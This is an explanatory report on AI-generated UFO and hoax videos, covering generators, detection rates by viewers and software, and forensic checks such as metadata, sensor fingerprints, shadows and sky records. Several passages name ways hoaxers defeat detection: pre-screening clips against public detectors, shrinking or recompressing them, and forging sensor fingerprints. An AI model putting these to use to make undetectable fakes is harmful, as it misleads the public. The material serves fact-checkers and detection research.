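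Open models matter because their developers cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. A company that runs a generator on its own computers can refuse requests, add a watermark or close the service. Shykula and colleagues left out official statements when they made clips with commercial generators, because the platform restricted that category. A request for a strange light over a field is unlikely to break such rules. OpenAI launched Sora 2, with synchronised speech and sound effects, in September 2025 and withdrew the Sora product on 26 April 2026. By the autumn it was planning a revival, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. The closure can have done little to reduce the supply of fakes, because competitors offered similar tools and people could keep using open models.

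### AI agents that operate 3D software

An artist can also make a fake in 3D software such as Blender or Unreal Engine, which avoids some of the errors described above. The artist builds a scene from solid shapes, sets the lights and moves a virtual camera through it. Barzolff made the Haiti clips in roughly this way. Because the program tracks every object's position, a craft that passes behind a palm tree comes out unchanged, its shadow falls in the right place, and the artist can film the same event from another position. Learning to do this well used to take years.

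AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer, can now operate 3D software. A Chinese business column, 深眸财经's *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can work in both Blender and Unreal Engine and do much of the work of a film's director and producer. The column also describes videos that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 makes by writing code. One such promotional film cost $2, and changing a shot means changing a few lines of code. Most of these videos are animated graphics and explainers, which nobody would mistake for phone footage. For hoaxes, the more worrying combination is an agent that builds the scene in 3D software, which keeps the geometry right, and a video generator that then makes the result look like a phone recording.

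### Two clips and their makers

At a US House committee hearing on UFOs in November 2024, a former defence official accused the government of running a secret programme to recover them. The next month, a video of three objects in the sky went viral with claims that it showed UFOs hovering over Maryland. Some people who shared it linked it to "Project Blue Beam", a conspiracy theory in which governments use holograms to stage events in the sky.

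Hillis traced the clip through a username still visible on it. The account belonged to Joey Malinski, a filmmaker, who had posted the video on TikTok with the caption "Near my house in Cockeysville, MD. Horrible name for a town, I know." The caption didn't mention AI, and it included a location and the sort of joke a real neighbour might make. But Malinski had pinned another video to the top of the account, titled "AI is real. Are UFOs?", in which he said that he had made a fake UFO video with AI and that it had got millions of views. A frame from the Maryland clip appeared on screen as he said this. He presented the clip as an example of how AI could confuse people.

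Hillis based the case against the Maryland clip on the username and this admission, and cited no fault in the picture. Of the four clips in the article, Hillis judged only the one from France by its faults alone. The other three led back to accounts whose owners had said they used AI.

The second clip appeared on 9 May 2026, the day after the US Department of Defense began releasing a set of UFO files. It showed an octopus-like creature with ten tentacles bouncing on the sea and then flying off at great speed. The caption on X read "Crazy declassified 1966 footage of an Unidentified Friendly Opus (UFO)". Fabian Stelzer, who posted it, co-founded GLIF, a company whose platform combines AI tools to make short videos. The supposed date helped disguise the clip, because people expect film from 1966 to be blurred and grainy.

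Stelzer's post carried the label "Made with AI". The video then spread widely, mostly in copies without the label, though *FAKE Declassified 1966 UFO Footage Shows Octopus-Like Creature With 10 Tentacles* (Payne, 2026), a fact check for the site Lead Stories, gives no view count. Payne found no version older than Stelzer's and no news report of such a sighting, and Hive's detection tool rated the clip 100% likely to be AI-generated. Stelzer's label is much stronger evidence than the tool's score, because it came from the person who posted the video. Payne also explains the joke. Opus is the name of a line of Claude models, and another video showed a rusting hulk shaped like the Claude logo, as if the competitor's product were a relic of the 1960s.

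Stelzer labelled the clip from the start, and Malinski admitted the fake after it had spread. Neither was trying to keep up a deception, which made both clips fairly easy to trace. Someone who wanted a hoax to last would post it from a new account, without a label, and say nothing afterwards. Fact-checkers are less likely to identify the maker of a clip like that, so the number of fakes they expose is only a minimum for the number in circulation.

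## How well people and software recognise generated video

When the maker of a clip does not say how it was made, viewers and fact-checkers have to judge it by eye or with software. In tests on clips from recent generators, viewers do somewhat better than guessing. Most published detectors do no better than guessing on clips from generators they were not trained on, though a few from late 2026 do considerably better, at least in their developers' own tests.

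### What viewers get right

In an earlier study, *As Good as a Coin Toss*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, Di Cooke and colleagues asked 1,276 people to tell genuine images, sound and video from synthetic ones. Overall, the participants did about as well as chance. A review of 56 studies, which Shykula and colleagues cite, came to much the same conclusion.

Someone who calls every clip fake will catch every fake without being able to tell fake clips from real ones. Newer studies therefore replace the single accuracy figure with two, one for generated clips and one for real ones. Shykula and colleagues did this for DF26, which contains 271 real and 2,420 generated clips of one person speaking in public. An estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, completed 232 sessions, labelling 30 silent five-second clips as real or fake in each. Half the clips were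 fake, though participants were not told this, and 20 of the 30 came from two other collections, whose fakes are mostly swapped or animated faces.

The participants recognised 76.0% of DF26's real clips but only 52.6% of its fakes. They recognised 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in the other two collections, so DF26's newer, fully generated scenes were harder to identify.

A streamlined version of LTX 2.3 fooled participants more often than that average suggests. When it started from the first frame of a real video, participants caught only 25.2% of its clips. They also called 24.0% of the genuine clips fake, so the LTX clips looked about as real to them as the footage they came from. At the other extreme, participants caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0.

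*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses RA-Bench, a collection of clips of wars, disasters, accidents and other newsworthy scenes, which are a little closer to strange lights in the sky than speeches are. It contains 1,830 real clips and 16,056 generated ones from nine generators, each given the first frame of a real clip and a written description. Twenty students, after some training, labelled clips as "real", "uncertain" or "generated". Three students judged each clip, and they could replay it or study a sheet of 16 still frames.

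Reviewers judged real clips to be real 71.9% of the time and generated 22.8% of the time. They judged generated clips to be real 33.9% of the time and generated 60.3% of the time. Results again varied widely by generator, with reviewers calling 51.9% of the clips from ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 real, but only 19.5% of those from the open model OmniWeaving. Individual reviewers differed even more. One caught 18.8% of the fakes and another 87.5%, and the share of real clips that a reviewer accepted ranged from 13.7% to 93.3%. Some people evidently start out suspicious and others trusting, so one person's opinion of a clip means little unless you know which type of viewer they are.

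Viewers can also be too suspicious of real footage. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 18 real and 18 generated clips without sound to 87 people with no professional background in AI or video, who were right 60% of the time. Among the real clips, they did worst on natural scenery, recognising only about 48% of it as real. Many sincere recordings of odd things in the sky show little but scenery, so honest witnesses should worry most about this finding.

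When a model extended historical footage beyond its original frame, participants recognised only 32% of the results as AI-generated, compared with 61% for natural scenes.

*Synthetic Realities* and DF26 differ on whether starting from an image makes generated video easier to spot. Sarfraz and colleagues found that clips generated from a still picture were the easiest to spot, at 79%, and clips generated from text alone were the hardest, at 43%. In DF26, clips that started from a real frame were generally harder to spot. The most likely reason is the difference in generators, since Sarfraz and colleagues used 2025 models and the version of LTX that fooled DF26's viewers came out in March 2026.

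The largest of the recent samples gives a similar overall figure. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 973 American adults in November 2025 on everyday scenes, with fakes from Sora 2, Google's Veo 3 and Midjourney. Participants were right 62.5% of the time. On average, their confidence in each answer about matched their accuracy, but they overestimated how they ranked against other people by 12.8 percentile points. Participants whose confidence exceeded their accuracy were more willing to share the clips and more inclined to think that people had made them. The study can't establish that confidence causes sharing, but it suggests that the viewers who share a clip are not the ones most likely to have spotted a fake.

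### What a viewer's verdict is worth

These percentages convert into likelihood ratios, the factors by which evidence multiplies the odds. Here they apply only to the odds that the clip came from a camera rather than a generator. When a viewer judges a clip real, the ratio is the share of real clips that viewers call real divided by the share of generated clips that they call real. That gives 0.760 / 0.474, or about 1.6, on DF26, and 0.719 / 0.339, or about 2.1, on RA-Bench.

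| Clips | Real clips that viewers called real | Generated clips that viewers called real | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF26, all generators | 76.0% | 47.4% | 1.6 |
| DF26, LTX 2.3 starting from a real frame | 76.0% | 74.8% | 1.0 |
| RA-Bench, all generators | 71.9% | 33.9% | 2.1 |
| RA-Bench, Seedance 2.0 | 71.9% | 51.9% | 1.4 |
| *Synthetic Realities*, all methods | 64% | 43% | 1.5 |
| *Synthetic Realities*, text alone | 64% | 57% | 1.1 |

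If a clip has an even chance of being genuine, a viewer's verdict of "real" raises that chance to 62% on the DF26 figures and 68% on the RA-Bench figures. A verdict of "fake" shifts it slightly more, lowering it to about 31% on DF26 and 28% on RA-Bench. A platform that relied on viewers like these to filter out fakes would let through between a third and a half of them and remove about a quarter of its genuine recordings.

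The ratios are probably lower in daily life, because all these participants knew that some clips were fake and were looking for them. People scrolling through a feed usually aren't looking for fakes or aware that any are present.

Viewers tend to be fooled by the same clips, so several comments calling a clip real are weaker evidence than the same number of independent verdicts. Five independent verdicts of "real", each with a ratio of 2.1, would multiply the odds that a clip is real by about 43. If the mistakes of RA-Bench's reviewers had been independent, all three who judged a generated clip would have called it real about 3.9% of the time. They did so for 1,080 of 16,038 clips, or 6.7%. Two more reviewers then judged those 1,080 clips, and both called 633 of them real.

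About 4% of the generated clips fooled all five people, compared with the less than 0.5% expected if their mistakes were unrelated, though lenient reviewers may account for part of the excess. Viewers accepted only 71.9% of real clips on average, so all five could have accepted at most that share. A unanimous verdict from five people that a clip is real can therefore multiply the odds that it is real by at most 18, and probably by much less. Commenters also read one another's comments, so agreement among a thousand of them is even weaker evidence.

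### Three kinds of detector

Software might do better, because a computer can measure things that people can't see. The simplest detectors examine frames one at a time. Developers train a neural network on frames labelled "real" or "fake" until it finds patterns of texture, noise or colour that separate the two groups. To rate a clip, the software scores several frames and averages the scores. This approach can detect a flaw in a single frame, but not a craft that changes shape from one frame to the next.

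Detectors that look for inconsistency over time are built for that case. ReStraV, for example, takes 24 frames from the middle two seconds of a clip, turns each into a point in a space of visual features, and scores the shape of the path through those points.

Multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, are the newest option. The user gives the model a series of frames from the video, often 16, and asks whether the video is real. General-purpose models such as Google's Gemini can attempt this without extra training, and some developers fine-tune a model for the task by training it further on examples with known answers.

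These models can also explain their judgements, but the explanations may be unreliable. When Liang and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to score five aspects of each clip, such as lighting and motion, it gave all five the same number in 55% of its complete answers. *Skyra* (2025), which introduced a fine-tuned detector, reports that an earlier one, BusterX++, caught a clip whose textures were too smooth but missed another in which objects broke the laws of physics in ways that people readily notice.

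Researchers usually compare detectors by AUC, the chance that the software gives a random fake a more suspicious score than a random genuine clip. Suppose two fakes score 0.9 and 0.6, and three genuine clips score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The fake has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a fake and a genuine clip, so the AUC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50%. Below 50%, the software tends to give genuine clips more suspicious scores than fakes. Reversing the scores wouldn't fix such a detector, because its AUC may be above 50% on clips from another generator, and the user doesn't know which generator made the clip.

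### Why detectors fail on new generators

Detectors often do very well on the collections where their developers first tested them, and then lose most of that ability on newer clips.

| Detector | What it examines | AUC on an earlier test | AUC on DF26 or RA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenD-PE | Single frames | 89.9% | 69.7% (DF26) |
| DFD-FCG | Change over time | 94.3% | 49.8% (DF26) |
| ForgeLens | Single frames | 92.9% | 61.1% (RA-Bench) |
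| UnivFD | Single frames | 89.9% | 40.7% (RA-Bench) |
| ReStraV | Change over time | 98.6% | 56.3% (RA-Bench) |

GenD-PE scored 69.7%, the best of the nine detectors that Shykula and colleagues tried. Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on RA-Bench, which together averaged between 43.9% and 57.3% depending on the generator. The earlier tests used different footage, so the size of each drop is only a rough guide. The ranking also changed, with UnivFD falling from second of six to last. No detector was best on every generator, so a fact-checker couldn't simply rely on the top-ranked one.

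When set to raise false alarms on 5% of genuine clips, the seven detectors caught, on average, between 2.8% and 7.5% of the fakes from each generator. A warning from the average detector therefore multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by at most 1.5 (7.5 / 5). For some generators, the detectors on average flagged a slightly smaller share of fakes than of genuine clips.

General-purpose language models were not much help either. Liang and colleagues tested ten of them in June and July 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro performed best. When simply asked for a verdict, it correctly identified 54.4% of the fakes and 72.4% of the real clips, so its verdict of "real" had a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, the same as a DF26 viewer's. GPT-5.5 labelled almost everything real, including more than 95% of the fakes. Google and OpenAI have both released newer models since.

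The training material partly explains the detectors' results in the DF26 test. All nine were trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection of altered faces. A fully generated scene has no original face to alter, so it lacks the traces that a swap leaves around the face.

Detectors have another problem besides old data. In *Beyond Generator-Specific Shortcuts*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) examined what a detector had learned from ten generators. They froze the trained detector and gave a very simple classifier its internal numbers for five clips from each generator. The classifier could then identify which generator made other clips 73.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The detector only had to tell whether a clip was generated, but it had apparently learned separate telltale marks for each of the ten generators, and a new generator might not leave any of them.

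When Zhou and colleagues disrupted the parts of a detector's internal data that most strongly identified the generator, the detector caught fewer fakes from unfamiliar sources, because some of those parts also carried general evidence of fakery.

A developer's own results for one detector can vary just as widely. *AIGC Video Detection based on the fusion of spatial-frequency-optical flow multimodal features* (2026) reports 97% accuracy on one category of generated clips and 37% on clips that Stable Video Diffusion generated from still images. It also reports that the detector needs significant improvement on videos from Sora, Veo and Jimeng, another ByteDance product.

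Detectors sometimes rely on shortcuts that have nothing to do with the picture. The Skyra detector receives each frame with its timestamp, and much of its apparent skill came from those timestamps. In its training data, 53% of the generated clips ended at exactly 5.00 seconds, but only 4% of the real ones did. Liang and colleagues used the generator Wan 2.2 to make two sets of clips from the same prompts and first frames, one with varying lengths and one fixed at about five seconds. One version of Skyra caught 33.8% of the clips with varying lengths and 96.4% of the fixed ones. When the researchers replaced the timestamps with frame numbers without changing the pictures, the detector's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on fakes and on real clips) fell from 68.5% to 54.4%.

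Training on current generators helps, but unevenly. Shykula and colleagues retrained GenD-PE on official-statement clips from one generator, HunyuanVideo 1.5, and tested it on other kinds of scene. Its average AUC rose from 76.0% to 82.3%, and it reached at least 93% on Grok Imagine, Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, none of which were in its training data. On Kling 3.0 it stayed at about 70%. Training on LTX 2.3 instead lowered the average to 72.3%. Developers can't easily tell in advance which generator's clips will improve a detector most.

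### What happens after a clip is shared

Clips of strange events usually reach fact-checkers as copies of copies, and sharing lowers their quality further. Liang and colleagues imitated the effects of sharing on 150 real clips and 1,350 generated ones. They treated both kinds the same way, compressing each clip twice, halving its width and height, cutting it to 8 frames a second and putting a small news logo in the corner.

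Researchers tested both versions of Skyra, with timestamps and with frame numbers, and BusterX++ on videos before and after a treatment that included compression, a smaller picture and an added logo. On average, these five set-ups caught 46.0% of the fakes before the full treatment and 1.4% afterwards, when they labelled nearly every clip real. Compression alone cut the average to 29.9%. Compression with a smaller picture cut it to 7.9%, and compression with a logo cut it to 14.0%, although a logo doesn't change the scene.

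The seven conventional detectors were already close to chance, and their average AUC fell from 51.4% to 47.3%. When detectors like these find nothing in a clip from social media, that is almost no evidence that the clip is real. A fact-checker will have a better chance of spotting a fake in the first upload, at its original resolution, than in the copy that went viral.

### Better detectors in late 2026

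Several groups have since reported much better results on generators that their software was not trained on. Zhou and colleagues built a detector called FORGE, which trains against an opponent that disrupts details that identify a generator but matter little for telling real from fake, so the detector has to rely on other evidence. On 29 unfamiliar test sets, its average F1 score was 92.6, about five points above the best of eight other detectors. (F1 combines the share of fakes that a detector catches with the share of its warnings that are right, and 100 is perfect.) *TRACE* (2026) reports an average precision, which measures how well a detector ranks fakes above genuine clips, of 95% across 11 unfamiliar sources, where the best earlier method reached 70%. Its score was lowest on Sora, at 84%. Several of those sources, such as Pika and Runway's Gen-2, are older than the models that fooled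 the viewers in DF26.

The method in *VAE Rhythm* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most interesting of the new ones because it needs no fakes to learn from. It relies on the way generators compress time. A generator's decoder usually rebuilds four frames from each step of the compressed grid, some better than others. Quality therefore rises and falls slightly every four frames, in a rhythm that viewers can't see. A camera records each frame separately, so genuine footage has no such rhythm.

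To detect generated video, the software passes a stretch of the clip through a publicly available encoder and decoder and measures how much the rebuilt frames differ from the originals. It repeats this 24 times, each time starting one frame later. The encoder handles frames in groups of four, and the error is smallest when these groups line up with the ones the generator used. The error therefore dips at every fourth starting point in a typical generated clip, but not in a typical real one.

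This score alone reached an AUC of 76.2% on DF26, better than all 15 detectors that the researchers retrained for comparison. They could compare 36 generator versions directly with real footage, and in 30 of them the rhythm was significantly stronger than in the real clips. At a threshold that only 5% of real clips exceed, the method flagged 34% of the clips from the typical generator. A warning therefore multiplies the odds that a clip is fake by about 6.8, far more than a warning from the RA-Bench detectors or a viewer's opinion does. The absence of a warning lowers those odds by only about a third, because the method misses most fakes.

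Sun and colleagues also trained a detector, CaDet, which was the best in their comparison on DF26 and on three commercial models from 2026. A variant trained only on real clips and copies of them passed through an encoder and decoder had an AUC of about 91% on a separate collection of generated clips.

The researchers expect the rhythm their method detects to last, because viewers can't see it and developers therefore have no reason to remove it. That is plausible for developers, but hoaxers have an obvious reason to remove it. The method weakens when the clip is much smaller than the generator's original output, so a hoaxer can shrink the clip to make detection harder. It also weakens when almost nothing in the picture moves, as in a film of a steady light in a dark sky. On Veo 3.1 it reached only 73.4% at the higher resolution and 57.9% at the lower one. Passing real footage through an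 encoder and decoder also adds the rhythm, so the method could flag a shaky phone video that an honest witness had "enhanced" with an AI tool.

A hoaxer can also run clips through any publicly available detector before posting them and keep only those that pass. If a detector catches 90% of a generator's clips, the hoaxer needs ten attempts on average to get one through. At about 70 cents a clip, that costs $7. The tests above used clips that had not been screened this way, so their results overstate how well the same software would do against a careful hoaxer.

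### How to read a score of 91.5%

Another video that spread on X after the Pentagon's UFO release of May 2026 appeared to show American soldiers discovering a giant UFO on the ground. For its fact-check *Video of giant UFO discovery in U.S. is AI‑generated*, the Thai public broadcaster Thai PBS ran segments of the video through Hive Moderation, a commercial detection service, and reported a 91.5% probability that AI had made it. Many readers will take this to mean the clip has an 8.5% chance of being genuine.

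A Hive score of 91.5% means a 91.5% chance that a clip is fake only under two conditions. Hive's scores must be calibrated, so that about 91.5% of clips with that score are fake, and the clips used to check this must have had about the same proportion of fakes as the clips that people now submit. Suppose the scores are calibrated on a mixture that is half fake. A score of 91.5% then amounts to a likelihood ratio of 0.915 / 0.085, or about 10.8, in favour of a fake. The same score means a 54% chance of a fake for a type of clip of which only 1 in 10 is fake, and a 99% chance if 9 in 10 are.

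Even before anyone ran the software, the close view of soldiers beside a giant craft was by far most likely generated or faked in some other way, so the score added little. A score would matter more for a clip that could easily be genuine, such as one of a light over a town, but 91.5% would be much less conclusive there.

Neither DF26 nor RA-Bench tested Hive's tool, so its error rates on current generators and on recompressed copies would have to come from other sources. It was right about the octopus clip, but one correct answer doesn't show how often it gives false alarms. Scores can also vary between segments of the same clip, so reporting only the highest will overstate the evidence that the clip was generated.

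Besides using a detector's score, Thai PBS ran a reverse image search, which found no match for the clip's frames, and found no sign of the video among the files that the Pentagon had released. Its conclusion calls the clip "highly likely" to be AI-generated, which is a fair description of the combined evidence. Elsewhere the article states as fact that AI made the clip. That claim would need stronger evidence than a detector's score, such as a confession from the maker or an original upload labelled as AI-generated.

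### Tests on UFO footage

None of these studies gives a recognition rate for UFO footage. RA-Bench comes closest, with "aerial anomalies" as one of its 44 subcategories, but only 12 of its 675 source videos belong to it, and Liang and colleagues don't report results by subcategory. A smaller study may have tested UFO clips on their own, but the main collections researchers use to compare detectors are not designed for that.

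The existing results suggest that clips of a distant light in the sky would be among the hardest to judge. Viewers in *Synthetic Realities* mistook about half of the real nature footage for AI. Reviewers of a speech can examine the speaker's mouth or hands, but a distant light has no such details to check. Software would also have trouble, because Gemini was less likely on RA-Bench to flag nearly still generated clips than ones with a lot of movement, and the rhythm that Sun and colleagues measure is faint when little moves. A ratio of 1.6 or 2.1 is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for a verdict on a clip like this.

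RA-Bench's method would suit a test of generated UFO footage. Researchers could collect real footage of the things people most often mistake for spacecraft, such as balloons, aircraft and bright planets, and have generators continue each clip from its first frame. Viewers and detectors would then judge the real and generated versions, first as original files and again after simulated sharing. The test would also need a separate category for clips of real skies with one generated object added, because a detector that scores the whole frame might barely respond to a change of a few dozen pixels.

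## How investigators check a clip against its source and the scene

Software that scores a whole frame may miss a change of a few dozen pixels, but an investigator can also compare a clip with things outside it. According to an outline on image forensics from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, a real photograph comes from one sensor, one lens and one encoder, and captures a three-dimensional scene under one set of lights. A false story about a clip can conflict with any of these, or with the place and sky it supposedly shows, even if the clip looks perfect.

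### The earliest copy and its uploader

Investigators usually start by putting still frames into a reverse image search, which looks for matching pictures online, and then work back to the oldest copy. The American fact-checking service VERIFY did this with InVid and RevEye for a video that seemed to show an alien in a Las Vegas backyard. The video included parts of a real local news report, but the alien came from a TikTok account that had posted it a day after the broadcast with the tags "cgi" and "blender3d".

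Mirroring or cropping a clip can defeat an automatic search. When a video supposedly showing a flying saucer filmed from a fighter jet spread in Taiwan, fact-checkers noticed that the digits on the display were mirrored. They searched by keyword instead and found the unmirrored original, which was about four months older. According to Taiwan FactCheck Center's *網傳影片「戰鬥機拍到飛碟」* (2023), the uploader confirmed by email that the footage came from Microsoft's flight simulator.

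Investigators can rule out a clip just by finding a copy that was online before the event. After a suspected drone incident on 13 November 2026 at RAF Lakenheath, a US air base in Suffolk, people shared a video of fast-moving red lights as footage of the incident. Full Fact's *Video of red lights in the sky predates suspected drone incident* (2026) found that the video had been online since at least 31 May, so it can't show the incident, regardless of what the lights were or how someone made the clip.

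Finding a clip's source can also show what kind of false recording it is. In August 2026 three clips spread in China, showing a triangular UFO at night, a "grey" alien in a restaurant and the US military touring an alien ship. *UFO“实锤”三连* (2026), a fact check by the Shanghai news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper), traced the triangle to AI generation, the grey to conventional computer graphics and the tour to a science-fiction short. A detector for AI video is designed to catch only the first. If the film-makers shot the tour with actors on a set, that clip might even pass a test of whether footage came from a camera.

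Some clips are labeled as AI-generated when first posted but lose the label when other people repost them, as the octopus clip did. EBU Spotlight's *Footage of UFO ‘following’ United Airlines flight is AI-generated* describes another such clip, which got more than 320,000 views through one account whose owner claimed to be an open-source investigator.

Finding no earlier copy of a clip is much weaker evidence than finding one, and AI generators have weakened it further. If, for illustration, 70% of false clips were old footage with a new caption and a search found 90% of those, 37% of false clips would produce no match. Finding no match would then multiply the odds that a clip is genuine by about 2.7 (1 / 0.37). If generators supplied so many new fakes that only 10% of false clips were old footage, 91% of false clips would produce no match and the factor would fall to 1.1.

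### The original file

A cooperative uploader may still have the original file. Phones add metadata to each recording, such as the phone's model, the software version, the time and often the coordinates, but platforms remove much of this from the copies they publish. Ali (2026), in *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection*, found no signed provenance data in AI-generated images collected from X, because X strips it on upload. Missing metadata in a shared copy is therefore no reason for suspicion.

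Metadata can contradict a story, for example by listing a software version released after the supposed sighting. An unfamiliar set of entries is weaker evidence against the story. In *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones*, Loison, Bammey and colleagues (2026) found 52 combinations of resolution and metadata entries in photographs from a single model, the Samsung Galaxy S25 Ultra. Entries that agree with the story add little support, because anyone can rewrite ordinary metadata with free software.

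An image file can also reveal whether someone has saved the picture again. JPEG, the usual photograph format, saves space by rounding the numbers that describe small blocks of the picture. If a phone rounds one kind of number to multiples of 3, and an editing program then rounds the results to multiples of 2, the values 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 become 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 16. The values 2, 8 and 14 are missing, although they would normally occur in a picture saved only once in multiples of 2. In practice, other rounding blurs these gaps, but analysts can often still find them.

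Such gaps refute a claim that the file came straight from the camera. They don't show that anyone changed the scene, because a messaging app can leave the same gaps when it re-saves a picture. A clean file doesn't prove much about the scene either, since a hoaxer can play a generated clip on a screen and film it with a phone, which will record the correct time and place of filming even though the event is fake.

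### The noise of a particular sensor

If the witness also hands over the phone, an analyst can test whether that phone took the picture. Farid (2015), in *Photo Forensics*, distinguishes two sources of noise in a digital camera. Stray electrons cause random noise that changes from picture to picture. But the cells of a sensor also differ slightly in size and material, so some always record a little more light than others. This second pattern, photo-response non-uniformity or PRNU, is stable and distinctive to the device. Roughly,

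recorded value = light × (1 + k) + random noise

where k is the fixed error of one pixel. A pixel with k = 0.01 records 202 when the true value is 200. In the dark, when the true value is 5, it would record 5.05, which the camera rounds to 5. The pattern is therefore easiest to see in an evenly bright picture, such as one of a cloudless sky, and a light in a black sky is about the worst subject.

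To extract the pattern, the analyst takes perhaps 20 photographs with the phone, smooths each one with software and subtracts the smoothed version from the original. The remainder is mostly noise. Averaging the 20 remainders shrinks the random part of the noise by a factor of about 4.5 (the square root of 20) but leaves the fixed pattern, which serves as the phone's fingerprint.

The analyst then measures how well the fingerprint agrees with the noise in the disputed picture, first with the pixels aligned and then with the fingerprint shifted by various amounts. The usual score is the squared agreement in the aligned position divided by the average squared agreement in the shifted positions. Analysts have often treated a score above 60 as a match.

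The pattern a camera leaves in its pictures doesn't reliably identify an individual phone among recent models. Loison and colleagues tested 600 pictures from 30 phones, including the iPhone 17 Pro Max, the Pixel 10 Pro and the Galaxy S25 Ultra, and compared each picture with the phone that took it and with others of the same model. The scores for the right phone and the other phones overlapped substantially, most of all for the iPhones, because phones of one model share part of their pattern.

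Subtracting the average score for other phones of the same model and software version gave better results. For instance, a score of 150 means little if the other phones average 140. But the analyst must first obtain those other phones or pictures from them, and 30 phones are too few to establish the very low error rates a court would want.

Recompression removes fine detail, which contains the sensor fingerprint. *Using Wavelet Domain Fingerprints to Improve Source Camera Identification* (2025) tested photographs resaved at three JPEG quality settings and found that matching got worse but still worked under moderate compression. Social media video is harder to match because platforms compress it heavily and phones steady shaky footage by shifting and warping its frames, which misaligns the pixels with the sensor.

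AI generators haven't made it less useful to check a clip for the fingerprint of the camera's sensor. A wholly generated clip has no such fingerprint, and ordinary AI editing removes a real photograph's fingerprint. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) reports that standard inpainting, in which a model fills in a chosen part of a picture, destroys the match across the whole image, including the background. If a witness's original file doesn't match the witness's own phone, the mismatch needs an explanation, though it could be an innocent one, such as zoom or an "enhancing" app.

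A match between a picture and a phone's sensor fingerprint is good evidence that the phone took the picture, but the object in it could still be a model hanging from a thread. Geradts (2026) also warns in *Evaluating the Robustness of PRNU Source-Camera Attribution to the Fingerprint-Copy Attack* that a match is strong but not conclusive evidence, because people can forge fingerprints.

### Shadows, perspective and reflections

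An investigator can check a picture's geometry without the uploader's help or access to the camera. A line drawn on a photograph from the tip of a fence post's shadow through the tip of the post points towards the sun's position in the picture, even if that lies outside the frame. The same lines for all other objects must meet at that point, on sloping ground as well as flat. If the line for a landed craft misses it by a wide margin, the craft was not standing in that sunlight. Lines along parallel edges, such as railway tracks, must also meet at one point or stay parallel in the picture, and so must lines joining objects to their reflections in a still pond.

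Shadows that clearly don't fit the lighting in a scene are strong evidence that the picture is a composite or was generated. Correct shadows are weaker evidence that a clip is real, because a scale model casts shadows by the same rules as a large craft, and 3D software calculates them correctly. Video generators don't calculate shadows, but a clip generated from a real photograph starts with correct ones on the buildings. Investigators can't use this test on a light in an empty sky, because there is no shadow to check.

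Shadows can also contradict a witness's timing even if the picture is authentic, as the ones on the Trents' garage did.

### Matching the place to a map

In April 2024, videos of spiral trails in the sky spread on social media. Members of Metabunk read the name Tekačevo, a village in eastern Slovenia, on a road sign in one video, and traced the trails to a plane that was relaying television signals. In another clip, filmed from an airliner, they saw part of the word "Howdy" on the wing, which identified the airline as Spirit. The passenger's social media posts gave the route from Myrtle Beach to New York, and a distinctive bridge helped them locate the plane.

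Investigators can also use maps to date a picture, because places change. DW's *Fake MH17 satellite pics* describes how the investigative group Bellingcat examined satellite pictures that Russia presented after Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 was shot down in July 2014. The group compared one of them with archived images of the same ground and concluded that it was taken between 1 and 18 June, about a month before the crash. Crops, scaffolding or a felled tree could similarly show that a UFO clip is older than claimed.

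Details that don't match the place where a clip was supposedly filmed still count against it as much as before, but matching details now give less support because someone may have generated the clip from a photograph of the real street. A slow turn through the whole surroundings is harder to fake than a fixed view, and recent roadworks in the right spot are better evidence than a famous tower.

### Comparing the sky with records

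Once investigators know the place and time, they can look up what should have been overhead. Flight-tracking services record aircraft, orbital data give satellite paths, weather stations log cloud and wind, and astronomy software shows where the stars were on any date.

Stars can also show when a clip was filmed. They move across the sky at about 1 degree every four minutes, so the height of a bright star above a rooftop can fix the time to within minutes if the date is known. The same stars reach the same position about four minutes earlier each night, so a star pattern seen at 10 p.m. looks the same at 9 p.m. about 15 days later. The investigator needs the moon or a planet to tell the dates apart.

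An error in how a clip shows the sky can be enough to refute it. In Full Fact's *Viral video appearing to show SpaceX rocket hitting moon is fake*, the Cambridge astronomer Matt Bothwell explains that no telescope could have made out the incoming rocket, and one heading reads "That's not even the moon". But the most useful result is often identifying the object, such as a plane or satellite that was in exactly the right place, because this explains an authentic clip without accusing anyone of fraud.

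Finding no match in the records is much less informative than finding one, since small drones and some military aircraft don't appear on public trackers. A sky that is correct for the claimed time and place gives only modest support. A generator working from a prompt alone is unlikely to put the stars in the right positions, but a hoaxer can avoid that problem by starting from real footage.

### The MH370 clips

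Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 (MH370), a Boeing 777, disappeared on 8 March 2014. On 19 May, a YouTube account called RegicideAnon posted what looked like satellite footage of three orbs circling an airliner, which then vanished in a flash. A second clip, supposedly from a thermal camera, followed on 12 June, according to 4orbs' *Satellite surveillance footage forensic analysis and authentication*, a page that defends the clips.

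The clips went viral on Reddit in August 2023. *Info about the MH370 UFO exposed as hoax*, a post on the site of the webcomic Sandra and Woo, records that month's arguments. It lists 20 reasons to take the clips seriously, including coordinates near the plane's last known position and the close match in timing between the two clips. Its first reason for doubt is "The videos have no provenance!" On 19 August someone matched the flash to an effect on a 1998 CD of stock explosions, but the writer rejected the match because it fitted only one frame. Despite the doubts, by 21 August the writer believed that the footage was real, except perhaps for the flash.

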